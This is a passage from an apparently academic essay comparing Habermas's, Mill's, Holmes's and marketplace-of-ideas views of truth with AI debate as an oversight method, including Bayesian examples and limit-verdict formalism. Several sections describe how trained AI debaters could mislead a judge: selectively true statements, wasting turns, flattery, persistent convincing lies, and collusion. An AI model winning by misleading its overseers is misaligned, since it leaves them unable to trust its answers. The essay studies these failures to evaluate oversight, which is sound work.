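Habermas's "everyone else" includes all the people he could talk to if his life were as long as human history, as he writes in a passage that Cormick (2020) quotes in *Habermas, Rorty, and the Problem of Competent Interlocutors*. This resembles Peirce's open community of inquirers. Habermas did not define truth as correspondence with reality because he thought "reality" could only mean whatever true statements describe, which would make the definition circular.

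Habermas described a discussion in which only the better argument could bring people to agree, and called it the ideal speech situation. He needed this ideal because people also agree out of fear, ignorance or habit, so actual agreement can't be the standard for truth.

### What serious arguers take for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the four conditions that Habermas came to regard as the most important:

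- Everyone who could make a relevant contribution can take part.
- All participants have an equal voice.
- They are free to give their honest opinion, without deceiving others or themselves.
- Nothing in the discussion or its rules coerces anybody.

In a list from 1983 he also specified that anyone may question any assertion and introduce any assertion.

Habermas thinks that people already assume these conditions whenever they argue seriously. Suppose a committee concludes that a drug is safe, and one member then learns that the chair excluded a chemist who doubted it. The member can't still say that the committee settled the matter by argument, at least until somebody has heard the chemist. This reaction makes sense only if the member had assumed that nobody with a relevant objection was missing.

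In *On the Pragmatics of Communication*, Habermas (1998) argues that a person who joins a discussion to become convinced of something has to presume that the others say "yes" or "no" only because of the better argument. Habermas accepts that this presumption is normally false. It still matters, because people lose confidence in a conclusion when they discover that somebody suppressed an objection or manipulated the participants.

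The assumption may not cover everybody. Cormick considers a bigot who argues about certain groups with people like himself but never argues with members of those groups. His behaviour is repugnant, but he doesn't contradict himself by excluding people whose objections he has never treated as worth hearing. So arguing seriously may commit people to treating those they argue with as equals, but not to including everyone.

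Habermas's reasoning also applies only to people who are willing to be convinced, but training rewards an AI debater for convincing the judge and never for changing its mind. If anyone in a debate has to make Habermas's assumptions, it is the judge, who reads the exchange to find out which answer is better.

### Communicative and strategic action

Habermas distinguishes two ways of getting others to cooperate. In strategic action, a person pursues a goal by appealing to what other people want or fear. These people may cooperate because of a promise or a threat, without thinking the goal has any merit. In communicative action, people cooperate because they freely agree that what they are doing is reasonable, and the action fails if they don't reach that agreement.

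A travel agent who earns a commission on trips to Bali and a friend who has been there may both tell a traveller that the beaches are good. If they learn that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, the friend will stop recommending Bali. An agent who cares only about the commission will stop only if the traveller is likely to find out. The two could say the same things for most of the conversation, but they differ in what would make them change their recommendation.

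AI debaters act strategically by this test, although Habermas presupposes inner states in people, such as intentions, that a language model may lack. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) applies his distinction to language models by classifying their behaviour without assuming that they have such states. That seems good enough for debate, because training reinforces whatever statements lead to a win, and this shapes the debater's behaviour whether or not it has an inner life.

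### Can rivals replace cooperative speakers?

Habermas's ideal conditions of discussion allow for rivalry. He describes argument as "a competition for the better arguments" that serves a cooperative search for truth. Academics, for example, can attack each other's papers fiercely and still all want to know who is right. AI debate goes further, because the debaters may have no goal except winning. Habermas was writing about people, so applying his view to AI debate requires inference.

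The best case for debate is that the quality of a reason doesn't depend on the motive for giving it. If the passport won't arrive in time, Alice's objection to Bali is a good one, whether she raises it out of concern for the traveller or to beat Bob. Habermas's conditions serve largely to prevent relevant objections from being left out, and a rival has a strong incentive to raise them. Cooperative speakers may spare each other's feelings or overlook a mistake they both make. Even when the debaters are trying to win, the judge can still seek the truth.

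Debate's designers also can't just ask for sincere speakers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas thinks that argument can't settle whether somebody is sincere, so people have to compare what the person says with what they do. If a son claims to care deeply about his parents but always ignores them, they have grounds to doubt him. Debate is meant for speakers whom nobody yet has reason to trust. The developers of a new AI system may have little conduct to judge it by, and rewarding debaters for seeming sincere could lead them to collude.

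The case against begins with the debaters' motive, since a strategic debater offers good reasons only when those reasons win. Habermas's participants may be mistaken about which reasons are good, but they are trying to find them. In debate, winning is connected to being right only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that isn't true for some kind of question, the debaters have no other motive to correct the judge's mistake.

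Rivalry also makes debates longer. In Kovařík and Carey's example of the ten conditions, two cooperative speakers could make the judge certain of the true answer by establishing five conditions each. An honest debater whose rival wastes its turns has to establish all ten itself, which takes ten statements.

The unrevealed coin is a harder case because more argument doesn't help. If it landed heads, two sincere witnesses would both say so, and the judge would have good reason to believe them, whereas two rivals can contradict each other forever. Sincerity is a source of evidence when knowledge depends on somebody's word, and a zero-sum contest removes it. Adversarial rules therefore seem a reasonable substitute for cooperative motives when the judge can check the reasons, as with a sum or the version of a software library, but a poor one when the judge has to trust a witness.

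### How debate compares with the ideal conditions

Debate fails the condition about who may speak, at least if taken literally. Only two debaters take part, and they may be copies of the same model. This matters less than it would in a parliament, because a debater can make any argument an absent person would have made. But two copies are likely to have the same gaps in their knowledge. For example, a nurse may know something about a hospital ward that nobody has written down, and neither debater can raise it.

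The debaters have an equal voice. They take turns and have matched ability, which makes them more equal than the participants in almost any human discussion. The inequality is between the debaters and the judge. In the simplest version of the game, the judge only reads and decides, and cannot ask what a word means or suggest a third answer. The debaters may also know far more than the judge.

Debate comes closer to Habermas's ideal in what participants may question. Each debater can challenge anything the other says and has a strong incentive to challenge whatever looks weakest. But neither can revise the judge's instructions on what counts as winning. A debater also loses if it abandons its opening answer, whereas in Habermas's discussion someone who came to doubt their own claim would be expected to admit it.

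Freedom from pressure has to cover both the debaters and the judge. Training penalises a frank concession that loses the debate, so the debaters are not free to give an honest opinion in Habermas's sense, even though nobody threatens them. The judge's freedom matters more, since only the judge's agreement counts. A developer can ensure the judge has no stake in the outcome and can forbid threats and bribes. It is harder to stop a debater from flattering the judge or wearing the judge down with a long, confident answer. If such methods win debates, training will reinforce them.

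Nobody can establish that a real discussion fully meets these conditions. Habermas's practical test, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is whether people who examine the discussion find obvious exclusions, suppressed arguments or manipulation. AI debate is easier to examine than most human discussions because it leaves a complete transcript that a developer can show to other judges. The developer can also run the debate again with a different judge, whereas few committees could repeat a meeting with a different chair to see whether the chair had influenced the result.

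Habermas's theory and AI debate differ most in who must agree. Habermas's theory requires the potential agreement of everyone, while a debate needs the agreement of one judge. The debaters needn't agree, and the loser may have had the better argument.

Rorty thought that a speaker has to satisfy only a competent audience, not everyone. Nobody defends a belief about trigonometry to three-year-olds, and a surgeon may reasonably decline to justify an operation to people who reject modern medicine. Cormick points out that Habermas had included a competence requirement in lectures in 1971, but saw that it was circular. People can decide who is competent only through a rational discussion, and that discussion shows something only if they are competent.

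In practice, the designer of a debate avoids this circularity by choosing a judge. For ordinary questions, the designer can choose one with a record of correct verdicts. But debate is ultimately meant for questions whose answers people can't check, and there may be no such record for those, in which case the circularity returns.

### Why agreement needs good reasons

The philosopher Albrecht Wellmer raised an objection that applies even if a discussion meets every condition. Habermas counts only a rational agreement as a sign of truth, because people can agree on anything under hypnosis. But as Ueda reports Wellmer's argument, "rational" here just means "justified", so an agreement is rational if the participants have good reasons for what they agree on. Those reasons then support the claim, and the fact of agreement seems to add nothing. For example, a theorem with a sound proof is no better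 proved when ten people accept the proof than when one person does.

Agreement can still be useful evidence. People who know they make mistakes have more confidence in a proof when nine others have looked for an error and found none. But their agreement is only a sign that the reasons are good, and the reasons could be good without it. Cormick similarly argues that ideal conditions allow a person with a good argument to present it, but don't help if nobody has one.

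A claim can also be backed by good reasons and still be false. Wellmer's example is nineteenth-century physicists, who agreed on Newtonian physics for excellent reasons and, we can suppose, after free discussion. If rational agreement were enough for truth, then either Newton's theory was true or the physicists' agreement was not rational. But the theory turned out to be false, and it is implausible to call the agreement irrational when nothing else was wrong with it. Habermas could reply that an ideal discussion includes all the time and evidence still to come, but then we could never know that any actual agreement meets the standard.

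Lafont locates the mistake in how the 1973 theory treats knowledge. On the traditional account, a person S knows a statement P if

1. S believes P,
2. P is true, and
3. S is justified in believing P.

Habermas's essay says that a statement is true when the claim a speaker makes in asserting it is justified. Lafont argues that this is either trivial or false. If "justified" means that the speaker knows the statement, the theory explains truth by assuming it, since knowing a statement already requires it to be true. If "justified" means only that the speaker has good reasons, the theory reduces truth to having good reasons, and the example of the physicists shows that a person can have good reasons to believe something false.

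Justification also differs from truth in that it comes in degrees and can be lost when new evidence appears. Wellmer says that truth therefore contains a "plus" over well-grounded knowledge. This extra element is a reminder that even people's best-supported agreements might be wrong.

This objection matters for AI debate because the training signal records only who won, not why. A judge might reject Bali because the passport really won't arrive or because Alice's replies sounded more confident, and Alice would get the same reward either way. Restricting the acceptance definition to what a judge would accept for good reasons after unlimited argument would require someone to say which reasons are good. If good reasons were just those that a judge would accept, the restriction would exclude nothing.

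### Habermas's revision

Habermas accepted that the theory had failed as an account of factual truth. In a 1996 essay on Rorty, he still held that a true statement would withstand every attempt to refute it, but added that "this does not mean that it is also true for this reason." He developed this position in *Truth and Justification* (1999).

Habermas had come to accept that ideal conditions leave room for error if they resemble discussions people can actually have, and no longer describe anything people can do if they rule error out. The difficulty is worst with time, because he thinks people can imagine roughly what an inclusive and uncoerced discussion would be like, but they can't bring future evidence into it. He also took seriously the complaint that a final agreement would be a strange thing to aim for, since people who reached it would have no further need to communicate.

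Habermas's revised view is realist. A factual statement is true because of how things are in a world that is the same for everyone, and people use argument to find out whether it is true when somebody has raised a doubt. He connects argument with action. People who cross a bridge take its safety for granted, but if it starts to sway, they argue about whether it is safe. Once they have considered all the relevant information and run out of objections, they have no reason to keep treating its safety as an open question, so they start using it again. Their belief that it is safe has survived the discussion, but the bridge still has to hold their weight.

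Commentators disagree about how much of the consensus theory survives in Habermas's later work. Cormick reads that work as a theory of justification, which explains when people are entitled to regard a claim as true. Ueda thinks it is still a consensus theory, but one based on agreements that people actually reach and that reliably capture the objective world. On both readings, agreement alone isn't enough to make a factual claim true.

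Habermas did not make the same change for morality. Rorty (2003), reviewing *Truth and Justification*, points out that for Habermas, claims of empirical fact have a "justification-independent point of reference" and moral judgments don't. A bridge may fall down whatever the engineers agree on, but Habermas thinks no comparable object makes it wrong to torture people. In his view, a moral rule is right if it deserves everyone's recognition, which it does if everyone concerned could accept it in a sufficiently reasonable discussion.

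Habermas's test for a moral rule is whether everyone concerned could jointly accept, without coercion, the foreseeable effects on each person's interests and values if people generally followed it. This gives him a partial answer to Wellmer in the moral case. How a rule affects people, and whether they can live with that, is among the reasons for or against it, so their acceptance isn't just a sign that some other reason is good. By contrast, whether a bridge will hold doesn't depend on whether residents can live with the engineers' conclusion. The moral theory is still controversial, and even philosophers who broadly share Habermas's approach disagree about how ideal agreement relates to rightness.

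### Facts, morals and personal choices in a debate

For factual questions, the revised view supports the test reading. The limit verdict of a debate about whether a bridge is safe might be excellent evidence, but the bridge could still collapse. Anyone who cites Habermas to support an acceptance definition of factual truth is relying on a theory he abandoned. His later account also suggests checking a debate-trained system by acting on some of its answers, where this is safe, and seeing whether they work. For example, running a computer program may reveal a fault that neither debater had thought of, however long they had argued about it.

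For moral questions, Habermas gives acceptance a much larger role, but everyone concerned must be able to accept the answer. Suppose two AI systems debate whether a hospital should give scarce kidneys to younger patients first. One debater can describe how the rule would affect older patients, and the description may move the judge, but the older patients still haven't said whether they could accept the rule. Habermas insists on real discussion partly because a person who reflects alone, however carefully, may misjudge what matters to others. He would presumably treat the debate as useful preparation for a discussion among patients, doctors and donors, and the verdict as at best a prediction of how that discussion would end.

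Irving and Askell's idealised person, who has all the knowledge in the world and unlimited time, would not meet this standard either, because removing one person's biases doesn't secure anyone else's consent. Habermas admits that real discussions can't always include everyone affected, such as a patient in a coma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that for many moral rules and choices people can reach only partial justifications, which no reasonable participant has defeated but which haven't convinced everyone. A judge who must name a winner can't report that a justification is only partial.

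The split is awkward for debate because the safety argument that Buhl and colleagues sketch leaves out questions involving value judgements. These include moral questions, for which Habermas thought agreement could define the correct answer. The argument covers the questions for which he thought agreement could not do so.

Alice and Bob's question about where to go on vacation belongs to neither group. Habermas separates questions about what is good for a particular person from morality, because the reasons depend on that person's history and values. If Tom wants to become a doctor, he needs to show that medicine makes sense for someone with his talents and background, not that everybody should study it. So a single judge may be enough for the vacation question, provided the judge is the traveller.

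Many real questions mix these kinds, and Habermas rejects the idea of a higher-level discussion that would sort them out. This is a problem for debate, which follows one line of argument. The dispute over kidneys might narrow to whether younger patients survive longer after a transplant. The judge could look up the figures and decide that point correctly. The debater who was right about survival would then win, even though an older patient could accept every figure and still reject the rule.

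## The marketplace of ideas: truth as what survives open competition

Habermas needed speakers who want to reach an understanding. In the marketplace of ideas, speakers may want anything, including to win, as long as nobody silences them, and the hope is that true opinions will do better than false ones in the long run. The marketplace is therefore the closest of the three older ideas to AI debate, where training rewards only winning. It is also the least developed as an account of truth, because its best-known proponents were arguing against censorship and mentioned the nature of truth mostly in passing.

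### Milton and Mill

In 1643 the English Parliament passed a law that required printers to get a licence for what they published. In *Areopagitica* (1644), the poet John Milton asked Parliament to reconsider. He imagined Truth and Falsehood grappling, and asked, "who ever knew Truth put to the worse, in a free and open encounter?" (quoted in Solomon, *History Speaks*).

Milton doesn't explain in his question why Truth should win, but he sets two conditions. The encounter has to be free and open, and Truth has to be "in the field", meaning that somebody has to defend the true view. An AI debate can fail the second condition. If the correct answer is Hawaii, but Alice argues for Alaska and Bob argues for Bali, the judge can't choose Hawaii.

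Milton also argued that even a wise licenser would hold back new truths, because a licenser's job is to let through only what people commonly accept already. A judge who rewards whatever sounds plausible has a similar effect on debaters. However, FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, notes that Milton opposed censorship before publication but objected little to it afterwards.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), gave four reasons for letting people contest any opinion:

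- The opinion that somebody wants to silence may be true, and only a person who claimed to be infallible could rule that out.
- Even if it is mostly false, it may contain a part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks.
- If nobody challenges a true opinion, most people will hold it as a prejudice, without understanding the grounds for it.
- The opinion may then lose its meaning and stop affecting how people live.

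Mill worried that people who already have the truth might hold it as a prejudice. This is a problem for AI debate because, after training, a user can receive an answer without any argument and would then hold even a correct answer as a prejudice. Partial truths are less of a problem than they seem. A judge who must name a winner can't combine two answers, but a debater who sees that both contain some truth can propose the combination at the start.

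Mill wrote that ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging a matter that isn't self-evident, and that the hundredth is capable only by comparison. He thought people manage as well as they do because they can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience. He thought both were necessary, since the meaning of very few facts is clear without comment. This puts him somewhere between Peirce, who relied on observation, and Habermas, who in 1973 relied on argument.

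According to Mill, complete liberty to contradict an opinion is what "justifies us in assuming its truth for purposes of action". He treats surviving contradiction as a test of an opinion, not as what makes it true. He says that even people who have invited every challenge are still "far enough from certainty", and should keep the invitation open in case there is a better truth to find. His example is the Catholic Church, which listened to a devil's advocate before declaring anyone a saint. AI debate also gives each answer an opponent whose job is to challenge it, whereas a book on the open market may never be challenged.

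Mill also denies that truth always triumphs over persecution, calling the claim one of the "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat to each other. In the chapter *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, he writes that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and that the authorities put it down every time. He thinks people are often as zealous for error as for truth, and that enough punishment will usually stop either from spreading. Truth's advantage, he argues, is that people will keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it.

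This advantage may not carry over to training. A system that loses debates while defending a true answer becomes less likely to give that answer, and after enough losses it may stop giving it. Mill relied on new people whom earlier defeats had not discouraged. A developer could imitate this by occasionally starting again with a fresh model and different judges.

### Holmes and the slide from test to definition

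The economic metaphor entered American law through Supreme Court Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919). The case concerned five people convicted of conspiring to violate the Espionage Act during the war with Germany (Teaching American History, *Abrams v. United States*). Holmes called it perfectly logical for people who are certain of their opinions to persecute those who disagree. But he thought that people who realise time has overturned many beliefs others once fought for will prefer "free trade in ideas". For him, the best test of truth was a thought's power "to get itself accepted in the competition of the market".

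Holmes calls market acceptance a *test* of truth. A year earlier, in *Natural Law* (1918), he had recalled a cruder saying from his youth, that "truth was the majority vote of that nation that could lick all others". Taken literally, this defines truth by numbers and force. Holmes partly defends it. He expects accepted opinion about the war then under way to depend a good deal on who wins, and he considers the saying correct in so far as it described our test of truth, which is to appeal to a present or imagined future majority that agrees with us.

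Holmes has now turned the definition into a test, but in the next sentence he goes back to defining truth. He supposes that it "may be defined as the system of my (intellectual) limitations", meaning what he can't help believing. It counts as objective because other people can't help believing much the same. A few lines later he remarks that "We have been cocksure of many things that were not so", which makes sense only if what is so doesn't depend on what anyone is sure of.

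The difference matters in his own example. If the victors' opinion about a war is only a test of what happened, it is a poor test, and a historian may find that the victors were wrong. But if their opinion defines what happened, the result of a battle in the war's last month could change who started it.

Even the best available test of truth can be wrong, so acceptance could be the best test without being what truth means. A careful writer could still confuse the two. If there is no better test to check acceptance against, nobody can point to a falsehood that the market has finally accepted, and "true" starts to mean no more than "accepted". In AI debate, the verdict defines who wins. On questions that nobody can check in another way, it is also the only evidence of who is right, so it is tempting to treat it as defining who is right.

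Holmes's imagined future majority resembles Peirce's final opinion, but Peirce expected real things to force inquirers into agreement, while Holmes thought argument could not settle some differences. He wrote that you can't argue a man into liking a glass of beer, and that when differences go deep enough, people try to kill each other instead. A majority opinion on such questions shows only what most people already prefer.

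### Markets supply what audiences want

Ingber (1984), in *The Marketplace of Ideas*, argues that open competition finds truth only if two assumptions hold. First, people must be able to discover truth whatever their income, experience or place in society. If these shape what people regard as true, discussion is unlikely to settle their disagreements, and the dominant view will owe its success to power. Second, audiences must be able to separate an idea's substance from its presentation, or the most attractively presented ideas will win.

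Ingber concludes that the marketplace of ideas favours views that support whoever already has power, because people absorb what their society believes as they grow up, and some groups have far more money and access to the mass media than others.

Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, take the economics more literally. They reject the thesis that people would possess more truth in total if only free-market mechanisms regulated speech, partly because its supporters misunderstand what a perfectly competitive market maximises. Roughly, competition gives people what they are willing to pay for, and people want entertainment and reassurance from speech as well as truth. More competition can therefore give readers better entertainment, such as better-written horoscopes, without giving them more truth.

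Even customers who want truth may not be able to tell whether they have received it. Somebody who buys a chair can test it by sitting on it, but Goldman and Cox point out that somebody who buys information doesn't know in advance what the message will be, and may still be unable to judge its truth after reading it. Wanting the truth very much isn't always enough either. They cite evidence that correction notices in physics journals do little to stop a published mistake from spreading.

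According to *The Worst Test of Truth*, mail fraud law and securities regulation are based on the assumption that ordinary markets are particularly bad at identifying truth, so the law regulates information more strictly there than elsewhere. An essay from FIRE, a free speech group, concedes that the marketplace metaphor doesn't explain why the flat Earth theory persists. It proposes that free speech is valuable mainly because it lets people find out what others really think.

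Goldman and Cox hold a realist theory of truth, in which the facts make a statement true. Their objection, like Wei Dai's question about judges' errors, applies only if the market is a test of truth rather than its definition. If "true" meant "finally accepted by the market", no market could fail to supply truth.

AI debate is open to much the same objection, because training reinforces whatever wins verdicts, much as a newspaper prints more of what sells, except that the judge is the only customer. If a second model predicts the judge's verdicts, its mistakes will also shape what the debaters learn to say.

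Debate has some advantages over the marketplace of ideas. A newspaper reader can choose a paper that agrees with them and never see a reply, whereas the judge in a debate reads both sides. The judge is also told to look for the truth, and a judge with no stake in the outcome gains nothing from a comforting answer. But a judge who wants the truth may still fail to recognise it, so debate depends on its central claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

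A court may be a better comparison for AI debate than a market, and Goldman and Cox end by comparing the two. They note that an open market for ideas has nothing like a jury, a small group that decides for the whole system. Courts also restrict speech to help find the truth. Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, which they cite, lets a court exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value. Designers of AI debate can set rules too, though some rules need judgement to apply. Kovařík and Carey point out that a program can block exact repetition, but a judge has to notice when a debater makes the same point in new words.

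Goldman and Cox add that a verdict is an action, and jurors may vote for one they don't believe, for instance to send a message. Similarly, the judge of an AI debate might rule against a debater for being rude while thinking it was right, and training would use only the ruling.

### When rivals bring out the facts

Under some conditions, self-interested speakers do reveal everything they know. Suppose a seller knows a used car's grade, from 1 to 10, and can prove it with an inspector's certificate. A seller with a grade 10 car will show the certificate. Buyers who see no certificate can then infer that the grade is at most 9, so a seller with a grade 9 car does better by showing the certificate than by letting buyers think the car may be worse. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade, until only a seller with a grade 1 car has nothing to gain by showing the certificate.

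Economists call this unraveling. Goldman and Cox stress that it needs very special circumstances. Buyers must be able to verify the information once they have it, somebody must be able to punish lies, and buyers must be suspicious enough to hold silence against the seller.

Competition can do some of the work of suspicion. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied this in a 1986 paper that Goldman and Cox discuss, on decision-makers who rely on information from interested parties. In the simplest case the parties know the relevant facts and can prove them. They can hide facts but can't fake them. Let *d\** be the decision that the decision-maker would reach with all the information, and let *uᵢ(d)* be how well decision *d* turns out for party *i*. The crucial assumption is that for every other decision *d*,

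there is some party *i* with *uᵢ(d)* < *uᵢ(d\*)*.

No other decision would suit every party at least as well as *d\**. So if the decision-maker is about to choose something else, at least one party would be better off with *d\** and can bring it about by proving all the facts. The decision-maker therefore ends up at *d\** without needing to be suspicious or know what each party wants.

A zero-sum debate with two possible verdicts meets the crucial assumption automatically, because any change of verdict makes one debater worse off. Ordinary markets don't have this guarantee. The Conversation's *Vital signs: the marketplace for ideas can fail* describes work by the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica, who showed that adding senders need not bring out more information. The senders may face something like a prisoner's dilemma, where revealing more would benefit society but each has private reasons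 to reveal less. Two debaters in a zero-sum game can't be in a prisoner's dilemma with each other, since that requires an outcome they would both prefer to the one they reach.

The other assumptions are harder to meet. Neither debater can prove how the unrevealed coin landed, or show the judge the flaw in an obfuscated argument. And in a short debate, no party can present all the facts, even if it knows and can prove them all.

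### How true statements can mislead

Kovařík and Carey isolate the last of these problems with a model in which each statement reveals one feature of the world. They leave out lies, reasoning that the opponent could point one out and the judge could test and punish it. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

Kovařík and Carey also assume, in a footnote, that the judge treats the revealed features as if they had come up independently, and ignores that a debater chose them.

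With enough statements from each side, optimal play leads to the truth, much as in the case that Milgrom and Roberts describe. With too few, the judge can go badly wrong, as the example of the ten conditions showed. This can happen even when the facts are separate pieces of evidence for and against an answer. Suppose the question is whether a used car is reliable, and the judge starts at even odds. Six facts favour the car, such as a recent service, and each is twice as likely to be true of a reliable car as of an unreliable one. Two facts count against it, such as a rebuilt engine, and each is four times as likely to be true of an unreliable car. The facts are independent given the car's condition, so the judge can simply multiply. With all eight, the odds that the car is reliable are

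2⁶ : 4² = 64 : 16 = 4 : 1,

which is a probability of 80 per cent. Now allow each debater two statements. The critic reveals both bad facts, and the defender can reveal only two of the six good ones. The odds become

2² : 4² = 4 : 16 = 1 : 4,

or 20 per cent. Every statement was true and the judge's arithmetic was correct, but the critic has made a probably reliable car look like a probably unreliable one. A debater who opened with the accurate answer, 80 per cent, would lose to one who opened with 20 per cent. Kovařík and Carey prove that when the evidence is independent, each debater has only one optimal answer, which is whatever the judge will end up believing. Well-trained debaters would therefore both say 20 per cent. If they had four statements each, the judge would finish at 50 per cent, and it would take six to reach 80.

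The case for the car rests on many individually weak pieces of evidence, like the slender fibres of Peirce's cable, and a short debate leaves most of them out. The same can happen in an open market. People may publish as many statements as they like, but no reader has time for all of them, and a reader may remember only two striking facts.

A less naive judge could do somewhat better. If both sides reveal their strongest facts first, no unheard fact in the car's favour can be stronger than the ones the defender has shown. A judge who knew that eight facts mattered could work out that the four unheard ones might multiply the odds by as much as 2⁴ = 16, raising them from 1 : 4 to 4 : 1, which is the right answer. Kovařík and Carey derive a general limit of this kind on how far the judge's belief may be from the truth. A judge can learn from this limit not to trust the verdict, but can't use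 it to find a better one, since the unheard facts might equally have counted against the car.

Kovařík and Carey also suggest checking whether the result depends on who speaks last, since a debater who knows the opponent can't reply can get away with bolder claims. Justice Louis Brandeis, who joined Holmes's dissent, had a similar concern about public speech. In a passage Ingber quotes, he prescribed more speech as the remedy for falsehood "if there be time" to expose it through discussion. If reversing the order of the debaters changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But the check can miss serious errors. In the debate about the car, the order makes no difference, and the judge is still wrong by 60 percentage points.

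A debater can also win by wasting the opponent's turns. Suppose the critic reveals that the manufacturer recalled this model because of its brakes. The defender must use a turn to show that a garage has already fixed them, which only restores the judge's earlier opinion. If proving the repair takes three documents, the defender needs three statements to answer one from the critic.

Short debates work better for some questions than for others. Kovařík and Carey describe a case in which each further feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. The judge can then get close to the truth long before the debaters have revealed everything, because the remaining features can't change the answer much. A developer who could recognise such questions would know where short debates are fairly safe, but Kovařík and Carey leave open which real debates have this property.

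### The four ideas side by side

The marketplace of ideas sets no end to debate. Mill wanted people always to be free to disprove an opinion, though he let others act on it in the meantime. Ingber complains that American courts protect speech while discussion continues but let officials stop it when it is about to lead to action, and he sees little value in a truth that nobody may act on. AI debate avoids this difficulty by stopping after a set number of statements, but it may stop too soon. The table compares AI debate with the older ideas on this point and four others, taking Habermas's view from his 1973 theory.

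| | Who argues | With what motive | Who decides | What evidence may enter | When argument ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Peirce** | Anyone who investigates, including future inquirers | To settle a real doubt | No one person; experience brings investigators to agree | Observations and new experiments, as well as reasoning | When more inquiry would not improve the belief, which may never happen |
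| **Habermas** | Everyone who could make a relevant contribution | To reach an understanding | All the participants, by agreeing | Any reason that a participant can offer and others can question | When nobody has an objection left, though a new one can reopen it |
| **Marketplace of ideas** | Anyone who wants to speak | Anything, including profit and power | Each listener, and in practice often the majority | Whatever speakers choose to publish, true or false | Never, though people act on what they believe in the meantime |
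| **AI debate** | Two AI systems, which may be copies of one model | To win | One judge, or a model that predicts the judge's verdict | What the debaters state or reveal, some of which the judge can check | After a set number of statements, or when a debater resigns |

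## Whether unlimited argument settles on a single answer

AI debate stops after a set number of statements, but the acceptance definition is based on a debate that can continue indefinitely. A question therefore has a correct answer under this definition only if the judge's verdict eventually stops changing as the debate gets longer.

To make this exact, let v(n) be the judge's verdict after n statements. The limit verdict is the answer a if

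∃N ∀n ≥ N v(n) = a,

that is, if there is some point N from which the verdict is always a. N can be as large as you like, and the judge may change their mind many times before reaching it, as long as the number of changes is finite.

The formula describes one judge hearing one argument. A different judge might settle on a different answer, and so might the same judge if the debaters made their points in another order. Anyone who speaks of "the" answer a judge would accept therefore assumes that the verdict settles, and that it settles on the same answer whoever judges and however the argument goes.

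### When the last speaker always wins

Suppose a judge always believes whoever spoke last. If Alice speaks first, v(n) is Alaska when n is odd and Bali when n is even. There is then no N after which the verdict stays the same, so there is no limit verdict.

Every actual debate in front of this judge still produces a winner. Alaska wins a debate of 99 statements and Bali wins a debate of 100, so someone who saw only the final verdicts might not notice anything wrong. Irving and colleagues take late swings in the judge's opinion as a sign that the method is failing, and they point out that a developer can measure these swings by asking for the judge's opinion after different statements.

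This can happen even with a sensible judge. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on when debate rewards honesty, assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it. But sound arguments may also have pseudo-defeaters, mistaken objections that convince the judge at first. The essay concedes that if convincing lies never run out, a human judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play.

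The essay proposes a scoring rule to discourage such lies. A debater who appears to defeat the previous argument gains one point, and the opponent loses two. The penalty is larger than the reward because the debate might end before anyone exposes a lie. Suppose it ends after each turn with probability p, and that the opponent will certainly expose the lie if it continues. With a penalty of one point, a lie earns on average

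1 − (1 − p) = p,

which is always more than the zero points for conceding. With a penalty of two points it earns

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1,

which is a loss whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to end.

An edit to the essay withdraws most of the case for this rule, because the rule depends on the judge recognising the exposure. The essay relies instead on a weaker assumption, that convincing lies always exist but are harder to find through training. This might be enough for short debates between real systems, but it doesn't support the acceptance definition, since a debater with unlimited time could find even the lies that are hardest to find.

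### A verdict that is right but never certain

In the second case, a limit verdict exists, but there may be no way to recognise it. Some computer programs halt and others run for ever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no single procedure can tell, for every program, which kind it is. A judge could watch a program run, one step per statement, and answer "never halts" until the program halts, then switch to "halts".

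If the program halts at step 5,000, the judge gives 4,999 wrong verdicts and is right from then on. If the program runs forever, the judge is right from the start. The judge therefore eventually settles on the correct verdict for every program. But a judge who has watched a million steps and still says "it never halts" can't tell whether that verdict is final.

In the same 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, Hilary Putnam (*Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*) and E. Mark Gold (*Limiting Recursion*) studied procedures that may change their answer any finite number of times. Such a procedure makes only finitely many mistakes, but Putnam writes that "we are never sure that we have the correct answer." He compares this to settling a question by "empirical" means, and Peirce thought inquirers were in much the same position.

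Putnam also worked out how far these procedures reach. They can settle a yes-or-no question about numbers exactly when one can put both the "yes" and the "no" in the form

∃a ∀b R(x, a, b),

where x is the number in question and R is something a computer can check. Whether a program halts on one given input passes this test. Whether it halts on *every* input does not. So no rule for revising one's opinion, however patiently someone applies it, ends up with the right answer to the second question for every program.

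Perfect debaters could settle in two statements whether a program halts on every input. Suppose Alice claims that it does. Bob names an input on which he thinks it runs for ever, Alice names the step at which it halts, and the judge runs the program that far. Alice can always answer if her claim is true, but if it is false, Bob can name an input on which the program never halts. Real AI debaters are programs, and no program can always find such an input. If a program could also reproduce the judge's verdicts, Putnam's theorem would limit what real debaters could settle even in an endless debate. Anyone who uses the acceptance definition therefore has to specify whether the unlimited argument is between perfect debaters or debaters that could exist.

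### Judges who start from different beliefs

In the third case, every judge reasons correctly and the verdicts still differ. Suppose ten independent pieces of evidence are each twice as likely to turn up if an answer is true as if it is false. Each piece doubles a judge's odds that the answer is true, so all ten multiply those odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Judges who started with different odds therefore end with different odds, even after seeing the same evidence.

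| Pieces of evidence heard | Judge who starts at even odds | Judge who starts at 1 : 1,000 | Judge who starts at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1,000 | 0 |
| 5 | 32 : 1 | about 1 : 31 | 0 |
| 10 | 1,024 : 1 | about 1 : 1 | 0 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000 : 1 | about 1,050 : 1 | 0 |

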